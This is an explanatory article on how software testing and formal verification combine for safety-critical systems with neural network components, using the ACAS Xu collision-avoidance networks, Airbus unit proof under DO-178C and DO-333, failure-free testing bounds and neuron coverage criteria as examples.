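# Combining software testing with formal verification for large safety-critical systems built on neural networks

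## Tests, proofs and learned components

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or do serious damage to property or the environment. Examples include railway signals, car brakes, insulin pumps and airliner flight controls. Nearly all of these systems now run on software, which engineers can check in two ways. Testing means running the system on selected inputs and checking what it does. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set.

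Engineers long wrote the behaviour of safety-critical software as rules. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners must carry, warns pilots of nearby aircraft and, if necessary, instructs them to climb or descend. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an expert system of numerous if-then statements, in which a small change can have effects that are hard to predict. Some newer designs replace part of the rules with a neural network. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from a trained neural network rather than written rules. Engineers can test learned components and prove properties of them, but both methods work somewhat differently than they do on ordinary code.

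### A neural network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. It consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.

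A ReLU neuron with two inputs, weights 0.5 and −2, and bias 1 returns 2 on the inputs 6 and 1, because 0.5 × 6 − 2 × 1 + 1 = 2. On the inputs 6 and 3 the total is 3 − 6 + 1 = −2, which is negative, so the neuron returns 0. With the first input held at 6, the output falls in a straight line as the second input rises, reaches zero when that input is 2, and stays there. Each ReLU neuron contributes a bend like this, so the output of the whole network forms a surface of flat pieces joined at the bends. If V is the list of values in one layer, the next layer is ReLU(WV + B), where the matrix W holds the weights and the vector B holds the biases.

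Training sets a network's weights by starting from random values and repeatedly adjusting them to reduce the error on a collection of examples. In safety-critical uses the weights normally stay fixed afterwards, so the network is an ordinary function that always gives the same output for the same input. It differs from hand-written code in that no single weight corresponds to a requirement. An engineer can read thousands of weights and learn almost nothing about what the network does between its training examples. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard-camera picture in which turning one pixel green changes a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green.

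### One line of code, tested and proved

The terms used in testing and proof predate learned components and are easier to learn without them. Suppose a flight computer stores the difference in height between two aircraft as a signed number d, in feet, and needs the vertical distance between them. A programmer writes a function that returns the larger of d and −d.

A specification is the precise statement of required behaviour against which engineers judge a test or a proof. A modest specification for the function is that its output is never negative. A tester runs the function on 300, −300 and 0, and gets 300, 300 and 0. The means of judging whether these outputs are right is called the test oracle. For this function, the tester's mental arithmetic is enough. In other cases the oracle may be an older program, a table or a human expert, but a good oracle is hard to find for many learned components.

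Three passed tests show that the larger of d and −d is not negative for three values of d, while a proof shows it for every whole number. The proof needs only two cases. If d is zero or more, the larger of d and −d is at least d, so it is not negative. If d is below zero, −d is positive, and the larger of the two is at least −d, so it is not negative either.

The function may run on a processor that stores whole numbers in 16 bits, from −32,768 to 32,767. Negating −32,768 should give 32,768, which does not fit, so on most machines the result wraps round to −32,768 and the function returns a negative distance. An input on which the property fails is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the property. The proof is correct, but it assumes that whole numbers can be arbitrarily large, which is not true on this processor.

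A passed test covers one input, while a proof covers a whole set of inputs, but only for the specified property and formal model. A test runs the actual program on the actual processor, including anything the formal model omits, but it reveals a fault only if it uses an input that triggers it. If only one 16-bit number triggers a fault, a tester who draws such numbers at random will find it once in 65,536 draws on average.

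Proofs about larger programs are too long to write by hand, so engineers use a program called a verifier. A verifier is sound if it never reports that it has proved a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier for the 16-bit function could check all 65,536 inputs, which would make it both sound and complete.

With more inputs that becomes hopeless, and verifiers reason about ranges instead. Say d lies between −8,000 and 8,000. Then −d lies in the same range, and so does the larger of the two. A verifier that looks no further cannot exclude a negative output and has to answer "unknown", although the property is true. Such a verifier is sound but incomplete. If it cuts the range at zero and treats each half separately, it succeeds, because in each half either d or −d is at least zero throughout. (Many verifiers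 for neural networks do something similar on a far larger scale.)

Soundness matters more for safety than completeness, though a tool that answered "unknown" to everything would be sound. A sound method can also have an unsound implementation. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented an early solver for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*. They ran it in floating-point arithmetic for speed, and acknowledged that their safeguards against rounding error do not guarantee soundness.

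"Never negative" is also a poor specification, because a function that always returns 0 meets it. The programmer can fix this by requiring that the output also equal d or −d, and the programmer's function meets this stronger specification within the range of ±8,000 feet. That still doesn't establish that the pilots need this number. If the danger depends on how far apart the aircraft will be in half a minute, the current distance is the wrong quantity, and no proof about the function will reveal the mistake. Checking that the specification is the right one is called validation, whereas verification checks that the system meets its specification.

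Aviation uses the term "validation" more loosely. In their 2025 review, Katz and colleagues classify simulation, flight tests and formal proofs all as validation. One trial they describe was also validation in the narrow sense. Nine months of flying a successor to TCAS across the United States showed that its logic for traffic alerts needed changes.

### ACAS Xu and its research versions

That successor belongs to the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) family, one member of which has become the standard example in research on neural network verification. ACAS X replaces the rules of TCAS with a table of scores. Its designers model an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which each action leads to possible next situations with stated probabilities. They attach a large penalty to a collision and smaller ones to alerts and reversals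 of advice. An algorithm then works backwards from the moment of collision and computes the expected score of each possible advisory in each situation. In flight, the computer looks up the situation and issues the advisory with the best score.

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its horizontal logic, the part that researchers have compressed into networks, chooses among five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. Seven quantities describe an encounter between the controlled aircraft (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder): the distance to the intruder, the direction to the intruder, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

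The resulting grid has 120 million points with five scores each. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) puts the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes and a thinned version at just over 2 GB, while older certified avionics would need a table under about 120 MB. The horizontal tables still take several gigabytes, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), which proposes a compression method that doesn't use neural networks.

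Julian and colleagues trained a network to reproduce the scores. One large network took up 2.4 MB and chose a different advisory from the table at only 2% of the grid points, but it needed fifty times the computing time. They therefore split the work among 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advisory and rounded time to loss of vertical separation. They simulated 10 million encounters and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, and the networks reversed their advice slightly more often. These results suggest that the networks and the table perform about equally well.

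These networks are research prototypes, and the ACAS X that regulators have accepted uses tables instead. The best advisory has the highest score in the 2018 work but the lowest score in the networks that the Reluplex team analysed, which can confuse anyone comparing papers.

Parts of ACAS X were not public, so Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems on the same pattern, HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS), for *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). The table compares them with the ACAS Xu prototype, using figures for the prototype from Julian and colleagues and Katz and colleagues.

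| | ACAS Xu prototype | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | 5 (turns) | 5 (turns) | 9 (climbs and descents) |
| Networks | 45 | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs per network | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| ReLU neurons per network | 300 | 125 | 125 |
| Size of score table | over 2 GB | 40.6 MB | 1.22 GB |
| Size of all networks | under 3 MB | 442 KB | 103 KB |
| Same advisory as the table | 98.0% (single large network) | 97.9% | 94.9% |

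HCAS fixes the speeds of both aircraft, and the original VCAS networks assume an intruder in level flight. A result about either therefore applies to a simplified version of the real logic. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, estimate that the full specifications have state spaces up to ten thousand times larger.

All three cases are convenient in that the table can serve as both specification and oracle. Christensen and colleagues use it that way, requiring the right advisory at every grid point. A network that recognises pedestrians has no such table. Even with a table, the help is partial, because real encounters seldom fall exactly on the grid, and the right answer between grid points depends on a rule of interpolation.

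### What a claim is about

A proof needs a set of inputs. For a system in use, that set comes from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which its makers intend it to operate. Developers of self-driving vehicles usually describe the ODD by scenarios. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) proposes defining it for aircraft by the data the component receives. Christensen and colleagues adopt an ODD of this kind for HCAS. It is a list of ranges, such as distances up to 56,000 feet, though they note that others have included weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time.

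*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) gives the overall system an operational domain and the learned component its own operational design domain (ODD). The separate ODD is useful for proofs because a verifier can check a range of distances but cannot use a condition like "light rain at dusk" until someone has expressed it in numbers.

The 16-bit height function also meets its specification within the ODD, because VCAS covers height differences of only up to 8,000 feet, which excludes −32,768, the input that exposes the fault. But this relies on the assumption that no broken sensor ever delivers that number.

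The height function was mathematically correct but wrong as a program. With learned components there are two such gaps, one between claims about the network and claims about the deployed program, and another between claims about that program and claims about the whole system.

A claim about the network concerns only the mathematical function it computes. Katz and colleagues used the Reluplex solver to check ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototype networks. One property was that a near intruder approaching from the left always produces the advisory "strong right". Six properties held on every network tested. A seventh held on 41 of 45 networks, and the solver timed out on the other four. The solver reached no answer on an eighth. Another property had a counterexample, which confirmed a discrepancy that simulations had already shown between the network and the lookup table it approximates.

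The remaining property was that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the networks acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, which the property did not account for. In effect, the verifier had exposed a fault in the specification, the kind of fault that validation is meant to find.

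The deployed program contains the network, converted to code with its numbers rounded to a particular processor's format, and other code that surrounds it. In HCAS, the surrounding code selects which of the 40 networks to run. In ACAS Xu, it adjusts the scores before the system chooses an advisory, for example to make the system less likely to end a strong turn too early. A property proved of the raw scores may therefore not hold for the final advisory.

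The whole system includes the sensors, the aircraft, the pilot and the intruder. It forms a closed loop because the advisory changes the flight path, which changes the network's later inputs. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) divides the research into proofs about the learned component and proofs about the system together with its physical dynamics.

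Julian and Kochenderfer call properties of the network alone "only sanity checks", and their analysis of VCAS supports this. When they assumed a pilot who reacts three seconds late, they could not rule out a sequence in which the network keeps reversing its advice until the aircraft come too close, even though each advisory suits the situation at that moment. Accidents can also happen when the software is correct but people don't follow it. In the 2002 collision over Überlingen, one crew followed the air traffic controller, whose instruction contradicted their TCAS advisory.

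Julian and Kochenderfer proved both research systems safe, under stated limits on how the aircraft accelerate and turn. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), however, there was no proof that the 45 ACAS Xu networks prevent a collision from every initial position. The system-level evidence for their safety was the collision rate over 10 million simulated encounters, which holds for traffic similar to that in the simulations.

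## Why conventional safety-critical software needs both

The simulated encounters could measure the risk of the ACAS Xu networks because near mid-air collisions were fairly common in them, about 1,450 in 10 million runs. Airliners have a much stricter target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the usual figure for civil transport aircraft, a rate of catastrophic failure conditions below 10⁻⁹ per hour. They don't consider this unreasonable, because by their estimate a critical system with this failure rate still has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft is likely to carry many such systems. The official requirement exempts software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini reject the exemption. However, nobody can confirm so low a rate by testing.

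### How long a failure-free test must run

Suppose a program fails at a constant rate of p per hour, whatever has happened before. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is then e^(−pt). A tester who has seen no failure in t hours would like to conclude that the rate is below p. If the rate were really p or higher, the chance of such a clean run would be at most e^(−pt). The tester therefore chooses a small number a, the acceptable chance of being fooled, and requires e^(−pt) to be no larger than a. Solving for t gives the shortest sufficient test:

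t = ln(1/a) / p

The tester's confidence is 1 − a. For 99% confidence, a is 0.01 and ln(100) is about 4.6, so a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour requires 4.6 billion hours of testing, about 525,000 years, without a failure. At 95% confidence, it requires 3 billion hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multipliers, 4.6 and 3, as a general rule. A more modest target of 10⁻⁴ failures per hour requires 46,000 hours at 99% confidence, which ten copies of the program can complete in a little over six months.

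Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testing to the aviation target would take more than 50 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour flight, and calculates that 10,000 copies would run for 114 years on average before the first one failed. It also considers running tests faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls to 1.32 years. But a flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so there is almost no idle time to skip.

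Finding and repairing faults one by one yields diminishing returns, because the faults that show up often are removed first and the rest take longer and longer to appear. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failure data from a command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and gaining confidence in the repair by testing requires another long run without failures.

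Some designers have several teams write the same program and choose the output by vote. If the versions failed independently, the probability of them all failing together would be the product of their individual failure probabilities, which soon becomes tiny. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independence predicts. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are difficult for everybody.

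The formula also rests on conditions that are easy to violate. Ladkin and Littlewood require that the testers detect every failure, so the test oracle has to be perfect. They also require that the operational profile, the probability of each kind of input, be the same in use as in the test. For example, some critical programs have a maintenance mode, in which they stop doing their normal job, that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs. Records of ordinary operation may never contain that combination. A customer whose installation occasionally produces it will see failures even if the program has run for millions of hours elsewhere without one.

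According to Littlewood and Strigini, someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failing. Anyone who wants to claim much more than this needs evidence besides the test. Proof is an obvious candidate because it covers rare inputs as well as common ones.

### What a proof leaves open

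Littlewood and Strigini had two reservations about proofs. A proof, or the tool that produced it, may contain an error. And the formal description may not match the real product, as happened with the 16-bit height function.

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for both kinds of problem in three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In a distributed system, several computers store copies of the same data and have to keep them consistent, even when machines crash or messages arrive twice. The developers of all three systems had written machine-checked proofs of their implementations. Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs by reading the code and specifications and by running the systems while a test program reordered network packets and interrupted disk writes.

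Eleven of these bugs affected the shim layer, which connects the proved program to the network and the disk. Verdi's server assumed that one read from the network always returns a complete request, and crashed when only part of a request arrived. It also cleared its old backup before it safely wrote the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. One of the eleven occurred in code generated from a verified source. When a recovering machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of stack memory, the working memory for function calls. The proof covered what the function computes but not how much memory it uses.

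Two more bugs were in specifications. IronFleet contains code that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled it by changing seven lines, and the system still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification omitted this behaviour and did not count it as part of the property they were proving. The last three bugs were in the verification tools, and two of those could make a tool accept an incorrect program.

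Fonseca and colleagues found no bugs in the protocols, the complicated rules by which the machines coordinate, in more than eight months of searching. Mature systems without proofs have many such bugs. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the results suggest that the proofs worked where they applied and that testers should concentrate on the boundaries of what the proofs cover. The team built testing tools on this principle that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

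A proof about source code also depends on the compiler, which translates that code into machine code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Each program had only one correct result, so a disagreement revealed a fault without any other test oracle. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested, including several routinely used for safety-critical systems, silently produced wrong code for some valid program. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 counted as greater than 255.

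One of the compilers, CompCert, comes with a proof that its translation preserves the meaning of the program. Csmith found bugs in CompCert too, including some that silently produced wrong code, but they were in parts that the proof did not cover. The blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes the team's remark that CompCert had none of the "middle-end" bugs found in all the other compilers, meaning bugs in the stages between reading the source and emitting machine code. In a comment under Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, someone who appears to be a CompCert developer mentions that Csmith later found cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error, which is inconvenient but produces no wrong code.

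Most proofs about source code also leave out time and hardware, but a flight-control program has to deliver the right value before a deadline. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* (Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, 2009) describes how Airbus deals with this. A tool called aiT analyses the machine code together with a model of the processor and computes an upper limit on running time. Another tool, Stackanalyzer, computes an upper limit on stack memory, the resource that ran out in Verdi. The time limit can be trusted only as far as the processor model matches the real processor.

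### Proof in place of unit tests

Avionics developers follow the DO-178 standard, which requires them to turn the system requirements into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then into source code and finally into an executable program. They must check the result of each step against the step before. How rigorous they must be depends on the component's assurance level, which is set by the harm its failure could cause and runs from A (highest) to E. Unit tests check each function against its low-level requirements, and integration tests check the assembled software on its hardware.

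This process has a good record. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reported that no fatality since 1992 had been caused by software that failed to implement its requirements. But projects spend up to seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, and the software keeps growing. Airbus and Dassault-Aviation adopted proof partly to save work.

Since 2002, Airbus has used a method it calls unit proof, with a tool named Caveat. During detailed design, an engineer writes the low-level requirements of each C function as a contract, with a precondition that limits the inputs and a postcondition that the output must satisfy. For the height function of the previous section, the precondition could be that d is between −8,000 and 8,000, and the postcondition that the result is not negative and equals d or −d. A programmer then writes the function.

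Caveat extracts the flow of data through the code, and the engineer compares it with the design. The tool then works backwards from the postcondition to find what must be true when the function starts, and a theorem prover checks that the precondition guarantees it. If the automatic proof fails, the engineer can complete it by hand with the tool's help or find out why it is impossible. The proof applies to the source code, so engineers also examine the compiler's output to make sure the proved property still holds in the compiled code.

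Airbus replaced some of the unit tests on critical software for the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport with formal proofs. Moy and Ledinot report that this took less effort overall than unit testing, particularly in maintenance, because the proofs can be rerun automatically when the code changes.

Unit proof checks each function separately, with stand-ins for any other functions it calls. It therefore misses faults caused by wrong assumptions in one function about what another does. For example, a proof of the height function doesn't stop another part of the program from passing it −32,768. Airbus kept its integration tests, which also cover timing and hardware. It needed them anyway because its engineers wrote the high-level requirements in ordinary language.

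To check for run-time errors, such as division by zero or a number too large for its format, Airbus adopted a different technique, abstract interpretation. It calculates ranges for variables throughout a program, as in the height example, and raises an alarm if a range includes a forbidden value. Some alarms are false because the calculated ranges are too wide. Souyris and colleagues report that a tool called Astrée analysed 500,000 lines of code with almost no false alarms, but only after its developers had specialised it for one family of control programs. Airbus did not treat this analysis as a substitute for tests.

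Dassault has experimented since 2004 with proofs about the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets. The aim was to show robustness, which means that the software still works correctly when its inputs are abnormal. Engineers stated a few hundred properties, most of them ranges that a value must stay within. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of them, and theorem provers dealt with the rest. Dassault had judged that testing for robustness would be expensive and inconclusive, so the proofs replaced manual analysis. An expert needed about a month to set up the proofs, which brought no gain for a single release but saved about a month of work on each later one.

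By 2018 Airbus had joined the two methods more closely. *Formalise to automate* (Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, 2018) describes a process in which engineers write every low-level requirement in a formal language. Software translates each requirement into a contract for a proof or into a test oracle, and the team chooses between proof and testing for each function. Proof suits ordinary C code, while assembly code and unusual C still need tests. The process uses a formally verified compiler and keeps the integration tests. Verification had grown to about 70% of development costs, and Airbus hoped to cut the cost of design and unit verification by three quarters.

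### What DO-333 lets proof replace

Airbus introduced unit proof under DO-178B, a version of the standard written on the assumption that software would be tested, so the company had to get the certification authorities to agree to its alternative. The next version, DO-178C, appeared in late 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Under DO-333, a proof can replace a test that checks the program against high-level or low-level requirements, for both normal and abnormal inputs. It can also replace some reviews of requirements, design and source code.

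*Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues, 2010) explains the conditions as the drafting group saw them before publication. The method must be sound, the formal requirement must faithfully express the informal one, and the developer must verify every assumption of the proof. If the proof is about source code, the developer must also show that the property holds for the machine code.

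The hardest problem was how to tell when verification is complete. With tests, developers use structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have executed. If a line never ran, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line has no purpose. A proof doesn't execute the code, so DO-333 replaces this measurement with four other activities. Moy and Ledinot show how Airbus carries them out.

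| What the developer must show | How Airbus shows it for unit proof |
|---|---|
| The proof covers each requirement completely, and its assumptions are justified | Engineers prove each property for all permitted inputs and verify each assumption |
| The requirements are complete: every input condition has a required output, and every output has stated input conditions | The tool checks that the contract covers all possible inputs, and engineers review the contracts by hand |
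| Outputs depend only on the intended inputs | Engineers compare the data flow in the code with the design |
| No code lacks a requirement | Engineers search by hand for code that can never run |

The approach in the second row can expose a case that the requirements omit, but no tool enables it to detect that engineers have forgotten a whole requirement. Moy and Ledinot add that errors in systems already in service tend to be in the requirements rather than the code.

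DO-333 still requires testing. Brown and colleagues wrote that tests would "always remain mandatory" and would be the main way to verify the executable program. Proofs can replace tests for particular objectives, such as limits on running time or the requirements of a single function, but developers still have to run the software on its target hardware. Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies* illustrates the evidence such a project produces, though it isn't a complete certification. It applies theorem proving, model checking (an exhaustive search through a model's behaviours) and abstract interpretation to one flight guidance system.

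### What a neural network lacks

The failure-free formula applies unchanged to a learned component because it does not depend on what is inside the program. A network that must fail less than once in a billion hours needs the same 4.6 billion hours of testing. Unit proof is harder to apply to a network because it relies on low-level requirements and human-readable code.

The behaviour that matters in a neural network is in its weights, which a contract for the code that runs the network does not cover. An engineer can write a contract requiring each layer to return ReLU(WV + B) to within a stated rounding error, and a tool like Caveat might prove that the code meets it, but the proof would hold equally for a network with random weights. Airbus can attach low-level requirements to each C function because an engineer decided what that function should do, but no one decided what each neuron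 in a trained network should do.

Engineers can still state requirements for the network as a whole, as Katz and colleagues did with their ten properties of the ACAS Xu prototype. Those properties are closer to high-level requirements, and they are far from complete. Under DO-333, a complete set of requirements specifies the required output for every input condition. The HCAS score table comes close to doing this. Developers of a pedestrian detector have no such table and supply labelled examples instead.

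Structural coverage and code review also lose most of their value for neural networks. The code for a layer consists of loops that multiply and add, and a single input will usually execute all of it, so full coverage shows very little. Researchers have proposed other coverage measures for networks. A reviewer can notice a branch in ordinary code that serves no requirement, but can't do the same with a list of weights.

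The savings at Airbus and Dassault came largely from repeating proofs after small changes to the software. When a programmer corrects one function, the others don't change, so their proofs still hold. Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so a proof about the old network doesn't automatically apply to the new one.

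## What testing can show about a neural network

Engineers can test a network without understanding its weights, because testing only requires running it. They still need a way to choose inputs, an oracle to judge the outputs and a criterion for stopping. For ordinary code, structural coverage is part of that criterion. It is a poor measure of how thoroughly a network has been tested, so researchers looked for something inside the network that tests could cover instead.

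### Covering neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the fraction of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The tester first rescales the outputs in each layer to lie between 0 and 1. If a network has six neurons with maximum rescaled outputs of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, coverage is 4/6 with a threshold of 0 and 1/6 with a threshold of 0.75.

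Neuron coverage depends heavily on the choice of threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) measured the coverage of ordinary images on eight networks and found an average of 86% at a threshold of 0 but only 1.2% at 0.75. Coverage also depends on the network. In the DeepXplore experiments, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in one network and 83.6% in another. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached close to 100% coverage. It is hard to say what a given level of neuron coverage means, whereas full coverage of ordinary code at least means that every line has run.

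A more demanding proposal starts from modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which avionics developers use for their most critical software. Suppose a program sounds an alert if the ownship is airborne and an intruder is either near or closing fast. The decision to sound the alert depends on three conditions, and MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the decision on its own. For example, one pair of tests differs only in whether the intruder is near, and the alert sounds in one but not in the other. Four of the eight possible combinations are enough to show this for all three conditions.

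*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. A ReLU neuron counts as off if its total is negative and as on otherwise. Two test inputs cover a pair of neurons in adjacent layers if both neurons switch between on and off from one input to the other and no other neuron in the earlier layer does.

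The analogy with MC/DC is loose, as one of Sun and colleagues' own examples shows. A neuron computes 2a − 7b + c from the outputs of three earlier neurons. On the first input, a is 0.4 and the other two are 0, so the total is 0.8. On the second, b is 2 and the other two are 0, so the total is −14 and the neuron switches off. Of the three earlier neurons, only the one that produces a has switched, so the tests cover the pair made up of that neuron and the later one. Yet nearly all of the fall in the total comes from b, which changed its value without switching. If b had stayed at 0, the total would have been 0 and the later neuron would have stayed on. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that on and off do not capture everything, and they add three criteria that also take changes of value into account.

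### Whether coverage tracks faults

A coverage score is useful if test suites with higher scores find more faults. Most studies count adversarial examples as faults. These are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make the network give a wrong answer.

Harel-Canada and colleagues took two standard algorithms for creating adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. They generated 2,095 test suites for their eight networks, two of which steer a car, and correlated neuron coverage with the share of successful attacks. Of 64 combinations of network, algorithm and threshold, only 2 showed a strong positive correlation, and 33 showed a negative correlation. As they gave coverage more weight, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. The extra coverage also skewed the tests. In one suite with equal numbers of each digit, raising coverage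 by about 40% led the network to answer "8" for 45% of the images.

Earlier work had reported that test suites with high coverage find many faults. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests this is because adversarial examples are everywhere in the space that coverage criteria divide up, so a search for them will succeed whether or not coverage helps.

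In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether coverage rises more when new inputs cause errors. They studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a network classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered texts that it misclassified or 5,000 altered texts that it still classified correctly. The misclassified texts raised coverage by only 0.32% more than the others did. In one family of models, a criterion that counts neurons pushed outside their expected range rose by 0.221 with the misclassified texts and by 0.216 with the others. Coverage scores were better at measuring variety, which they tracked in 26 of 33 configurations, so testers might use them to detect a repetitive test suite.

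One of the best-known newer criteria, neural coverage, scores a set of tests by the variance of neuron outputs. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding tests can lower this score. Outputs of 10 and −10 have a variance of 100, but adding outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The criterion's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest. The score also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

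Adversarial examples are a narrow kind of fault. Kim and colleagues prefer to plant artificial faults that imitate developers' mistakes and count how many a test suite detects. This method might still show that one of the coverage criteria is useful. But on present evidence, none of the criteria can replace structural coverage in the process DO-178C describes.

### Judging the outputs

The usual oracle for testing a learned component is a set of labels that people assign by looking at each image. Labeling is slow, and the labels are sometimes wrong. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, testers cannot use a raw error count to establish a failure rate much below that. They can recheck the cases where the network's output and the label disagree, but they will miss those where both are wrong in the same way.

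Testers can avoid labelling inputs by comparing the network with a reference model, which is another program that does the same job. The ACAS Xu score table is an unusually good reference model. DeepXplore runs several networks trained for the same task and keeps the altered images on which at least one disagrees with the others. Csmith found compiler bugs in much the same way. But networks trained on similar data may well share mistakes, as the 27 program versions in the Knight and Leveson experiment did, and comparing the networks won't reveal the mistakes they share.

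In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a known way and checks that the output changes as it should. This requires neither labels nor a second program. The rule linking the two changes is called a metamorphic relation. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe two such tools for driving. DeepTest applies geometric transformations to road images and checks the steering angle, while DeepRoad uses a generative network to add rain or snow. For horizontal collision avoidance, a natural relation is that mirroring an encounter should turn "strong left" into "strong right".

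Relations need as much care as any other specification. An exactly head-on encounter is its own mirror image, so any system that advises a turn there breaks the mirror relation, and the tester has to exclude that case. Transformations can also destroy information the network needs. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that DeepXplore and DeepTest had turned many driving scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the right answer. Even a sound relation checks only consistency, so a network that always answers "clear of conflict" satisfies the mirror relation.

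### A bound on the failure rate

Given an oracle, testers can estimate how often the network fails. Suppose they draw n inputs at random and the network fails on k of them. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. The testers choose a small chance a of being fooled and find the p at which this sum equals a. That value is an upper bound on the failure probability with confidence 1 − a. It is called exact because it comes from the binomial distribution itself and not from an approximation. When k is 0, the sum is just (1 − p)ⁿ, and the bound is

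p = 1 − a^(1/n).

If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 0.00046, or about 1 in 2,170. The failure-free formula for hours of operation gives the same figure, 4.6 divided by 10,000. With three failures, the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000, more than three times the observed rate.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which camera images often aren't. At 30 frames a second, 10,000 frames cover less than six minutes of driving and may show the same few pedestrians in the same light. If the frames come from 100 separate scenes, and the network gets each scene either entirely right or entirely wrong, the testers have only 100 independent results, and the bound is 4.5% of scenes. Reusing tests can also be a problem, because if developers retrain the network until it passes a particular set of images, those images are no longer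 a random sample of the images it will process in use.

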